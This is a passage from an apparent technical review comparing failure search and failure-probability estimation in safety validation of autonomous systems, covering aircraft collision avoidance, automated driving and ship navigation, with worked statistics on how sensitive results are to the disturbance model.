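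OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Estimating a rate of 1 in 200,000 with a 10% relative error would take about 20 million replies. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for failures that rare.

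## When is a search enough, and when is an estimate needed?

A search is enough when engineers' next step is to repair whatever it finds. They need an estimate for decisions that depend on how often the system fails, such as whether to put it into service or which of two designs to keep. The main objection to estimates is that they rest on a disturbance model that may be wrong.

### The case for search

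Engineers can replay a failing run, find the moment when the system went wrong, change the system and run the same disturbances again. They can't do this with only a failure probability, such as 3 in 100,000. Finding failures can also be cheap. Warner and colleagues estimated that, once the adversary had been trained, finding each truck collision cost about 2 cents of cloud computing with AST and 52 cents with diffusion-based sampling.

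Plain falsification needs no disturbance model, so testers can use it when nobody knows how likely each situation is. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started from crash reports that the US road-safety regulator collects on automated vehicles. A language model turned the written descriptions into scenarios for a driving simulator. Parashar and Fan sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and built one scenario for each.

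Only one of the 235 crashes they kept had happened on a traffic circle, but the 20 tests still included a traffic circle. Including rare cases makes a small set of tests more varied, but it also means the share of failing tests is not a failure rate. A failure rate can't be calculated from the crash reports either, because they leave out drives that ended safely.

Some searches take a lot of computation. Sitorus and colleagues took an average of 5.4 days to train each ship adversary with memory on 64 processor cores. The training covered well over a million simulated voyages. A million Monte Carlo runs could estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%, but this would require a realistic model of how other ships behave, which the study did not have.

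### The case for estimation

Engineers cannot repair every failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that, with current technology, a perception component may occasionally miss an object. Katz and colleagues describe situations in which neither a climb nor a descent would prevent a collision, so the ACAS X logic gives no advice. A thorough search will always find failures in such a system, so finding one does not show whether the system is fit for use. Someone has to set an acceptable failure rate and check that the system meets it.

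A rate applies only to stated conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, which means it may miss at most one person in a million in the environment where it will operate. If 100 people a year stepped onto the tracks, that would allow one miss every 10,000 years on average.

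Comparing designs also requires probabilities. Aviation authorities use the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when a collision avoidance system is in use divided by the probability when it is not. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS, one such system, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its advice.

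Safety also has to be weighed against nuisance alerts, which distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. The ACAS X designers assigned a large penalty to collisions and a smaller one to alerts, then computed the logic that minimised the expected total penalty. A list of failures could not have settled this trade-off, because it would not show how many unnecessary alerts come with each collision avoided.

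The rate at which a search finds failures is a poor substitute for an estimate of failure probability. The adversary that Sitorus and colleagues trained caused collisions in 68% of traffic situations when the ship avoided danger by turning to starboard. When they changed the rule so that the ship turned to port, the same adversary caused collisions in 19%. After further training against both rules, it caused collisions in 55% with either one. The first two figures differed because the adversary had trained against only the starboard rule, so an engineer who compared them would have wrongly concluded that turning to port was much safer.

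Failure rates can also show which repairs matter most. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. A thousand such faults would together cause as many failures as one fault that causes a failure every five years.

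### What if the disturbance model is wrong?

In the one-number example, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.1 leaves the most likely failure at 4 but makes failure more than four times as probable, because the threshold is then only 4/1.1, or 3.64, standard deviations from the mean. The same error matters more when failures are rarer:

| Failure threshold | Probability, standard deviation 1 | Probability, standard deviation 1.1 | Increase |
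|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 3.17 in 100,000 | 13.8 in 100,000 | 4.4 times |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 25 in a billion | 25 times |

More simulation does not reduce the error from the noise model. With a good proposal, 450 runs bring the sampling error down to 10%. To keep the noise-model error equally small, the engineers would need to know the standard deviation of the noise to within about 0.6%. That takes about 14,000 independent measurements, even if the noise is exactly normal.

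Comparisons between designs can be more robust than the estimates themselves. Suppose a second design fails only when x reaches 4.2. Its failure probability is 42% of the first design's under the original model and 49% with the wider noise, so it is safer in both cases. But the order can change if the designs fail for different reasons. For example, if only one design is sensitive to wind, an error in the wind model changes only that design's estimate.

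Disturbance models vary widely in quality. Researchers built the US encounter models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks, but Katz and colleagues note that developers of new aircraft types may have to rely on expert judgement. Wang and colleagues assumed that sensor noise in their junction tests was normally distributed, and chose its scale themselves.

One response is to repeat the calculation with different values for the uncertain parameters, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) does for accident rates. This shows which parameters matter most, and whether any of those are hard to measure because they concern very rare events.

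The simulator can also be wrong. In an illustrative example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. An improved simulator gives 2.9%, close enough to pass their test of agreement. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios then give a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, but that interval covers only the simulator's rate. Based on the 500 road scenarios alone, the real rate could be from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

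### The most likely failure depends on the model too

The most likely failure stayed at 4 because the example has only one disturbance and one failure region. Suppose instead that a system fails when a sensor error reaches 4 or a wind gust reaches 4.2, and that the model treats both as standard normal. The most likely failure is then the sensor failure, which has about 2.3 times the density of the wind failure.

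If the wind's standard deviation is really 1.1, the wind failure is 3.82 standard deviations from the mean, and its density is about twice that of the sensor failure. A perfect search that used the original model would wrongly rank the sensor failure first. Engineers who made repairs in that order would start with sensor failures, although wind failures are about twice as common.

If both standard deviations were 10% too low, the order of failures by likelihood would not change for runs of equal length. A most-likely-failure search therefore needs the relative sizes of the disturbances to be right, while an estimate also needs their absolute sizes. Plain falsification needs neither, but the tester still has to decide which disturbances to permit.

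### Treating the noise model as an upper limit

Real sensors have complex, skewed noise that is expensive to measure and varies with the hardware. Warner and colleagues treat their sensor requirement as an upper limit on the noise, so they don't have to measure it.

The simulated truck is a cautious stand-in for the real one only if less noise never causes more failures. When only the scale of the noise changes, this is guaranteed if every failing sequence still fails after all its errors are multiplied by any one number above 1. Any draw that fails at the smaller scale then also fails at the larger one, so the larger noise causes at least as many failures. The one-number example meets this condition because a number of 4 or more stays at 4 or more when multiplied by a number above 1.

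A real planner may not meet this condition. Suppose a planner rejects any reading with an error above 5 as faulty, so that only errors between 4 and 5 cause a failure. With a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 10, which the requirement allows, the planner fails in 3.6% of runs. With a better sensor, whose standard deviation is 4.5, it fails in 5.4%, because more of the errors are small enough for the planner to accept.

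With a single normal disturbance, this reversal can happen only if some failures lie within one standard deviation of zero, so it does not affect rare failures in the tail. With many disturbances, it can affect rare failures too, because the limit for n disturbances is √n standard deviations, which is about how far an ordinary run lies from the origin. A failing run with slightly less total noise than usual can therefore become more likely as the noise shrinks.

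The requirement also has to limit the correlation between errors at different steps. In the 16-step version of the example, suppose each error has a standard deviation of only 0.9, but any two errors have a correlation of 0.1. The errors then cancel less, and the failure probability rises from 3.17 to about 247 in 100,000. A sensor could therefore meet a limit on individual errors and still cause far more failures than the model predicts.

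A tester can check the scaling condition by taking the failures a search has found, multiplying their errors by 1.5 or 2, and simulating them again. If any of the larger versions pass, the condition is false. If they all fail, the upper limit is more credible but still unproven.

Assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when they use incomplete logs conservatively, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Some logs record that the monitor made a mistake, but not whether it intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger.

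### What practitioners say

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on testing automated driving with 21 practitioners at one car company. Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions, and a group of five rated them. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. In these systems, a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. The next question, at 4.2, was how to validate a simulator.

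Song and colleagues found 17 relevant studies. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, which is mainly a search task, and one aims to improve coverage. One of the sixteen also estimates a failure probability, using subset simulation and traffic scenarios learned from real data. The practitioners said their company already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly on realistic scenarios, which have many dimensions.

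They considered most of the search methods promising. They particularly valued one that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle safely, so engineers can't dismiss a crash as unavoidable. Their main concern was realism: they questioned methods that look only for rule violations or alter individual pixels, and preferred methods that learn from real traffic. In effect, they wanted the search to include at least a rough disturbance model.

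They had not settled how much coverage is enough. The review covers only one company, and its literature search focused on end-to-end systems, so the large share of search studies does not show how the industry divides its testing effort.

### Combining search and estimation

The ACAS X programme ran searches and Monte Carlo studies side by side, but the two can also feed into each other. Zhao and colleagues divide operation into kinds of scenario, estimate the failure probability within each kind, and weight the results by how often each kind occurs:

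P_fail = the sum over all kinds of (share of operation × failure probability within that kind).

Suppose cut-ins make up 2% of scenarios and lead to failure 1 time in 1,000, while all other scenarios do so 1 time in 100,000. The overall failure probability is then about 3.0 in 100,000. A search can help build the importance-sampling proposal for cut-ins, where failures are concentrated. If cut-ins are instead 4% of scenarios, the overall probability rises to about 5.0 in 100,000, so doubling their share has a smaller effect here than the 10% error in the noise did earlier. Such shares also change over time, for example when new roads open.

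*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes another way to divide the work. The tester estimates how often a fairly common trigger occurs and, separately, how often the trigger leads to dangerous behaviour. If these probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, about 110,000 observations are enough to estimate their product with a relative error of 14%. Counting the dangerous behaviour directly would take about 5 million runs for the same accuracy. Recordings from an older system can supply some of the data, but only if the tester can show that they are still valid for the new one.

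Search results can also be used to improve a design, and failure rates can then be compared to check whether it improved. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, a planner generates 200 possible failures at each time step and considers the 40 least safe when it chooses a manoeuvre. In simulation, it failed less often than a simple driver model (p = 0.002). The study also compared how often each car was delayed, because a planner could avoid every crash at a junction by never entering it.
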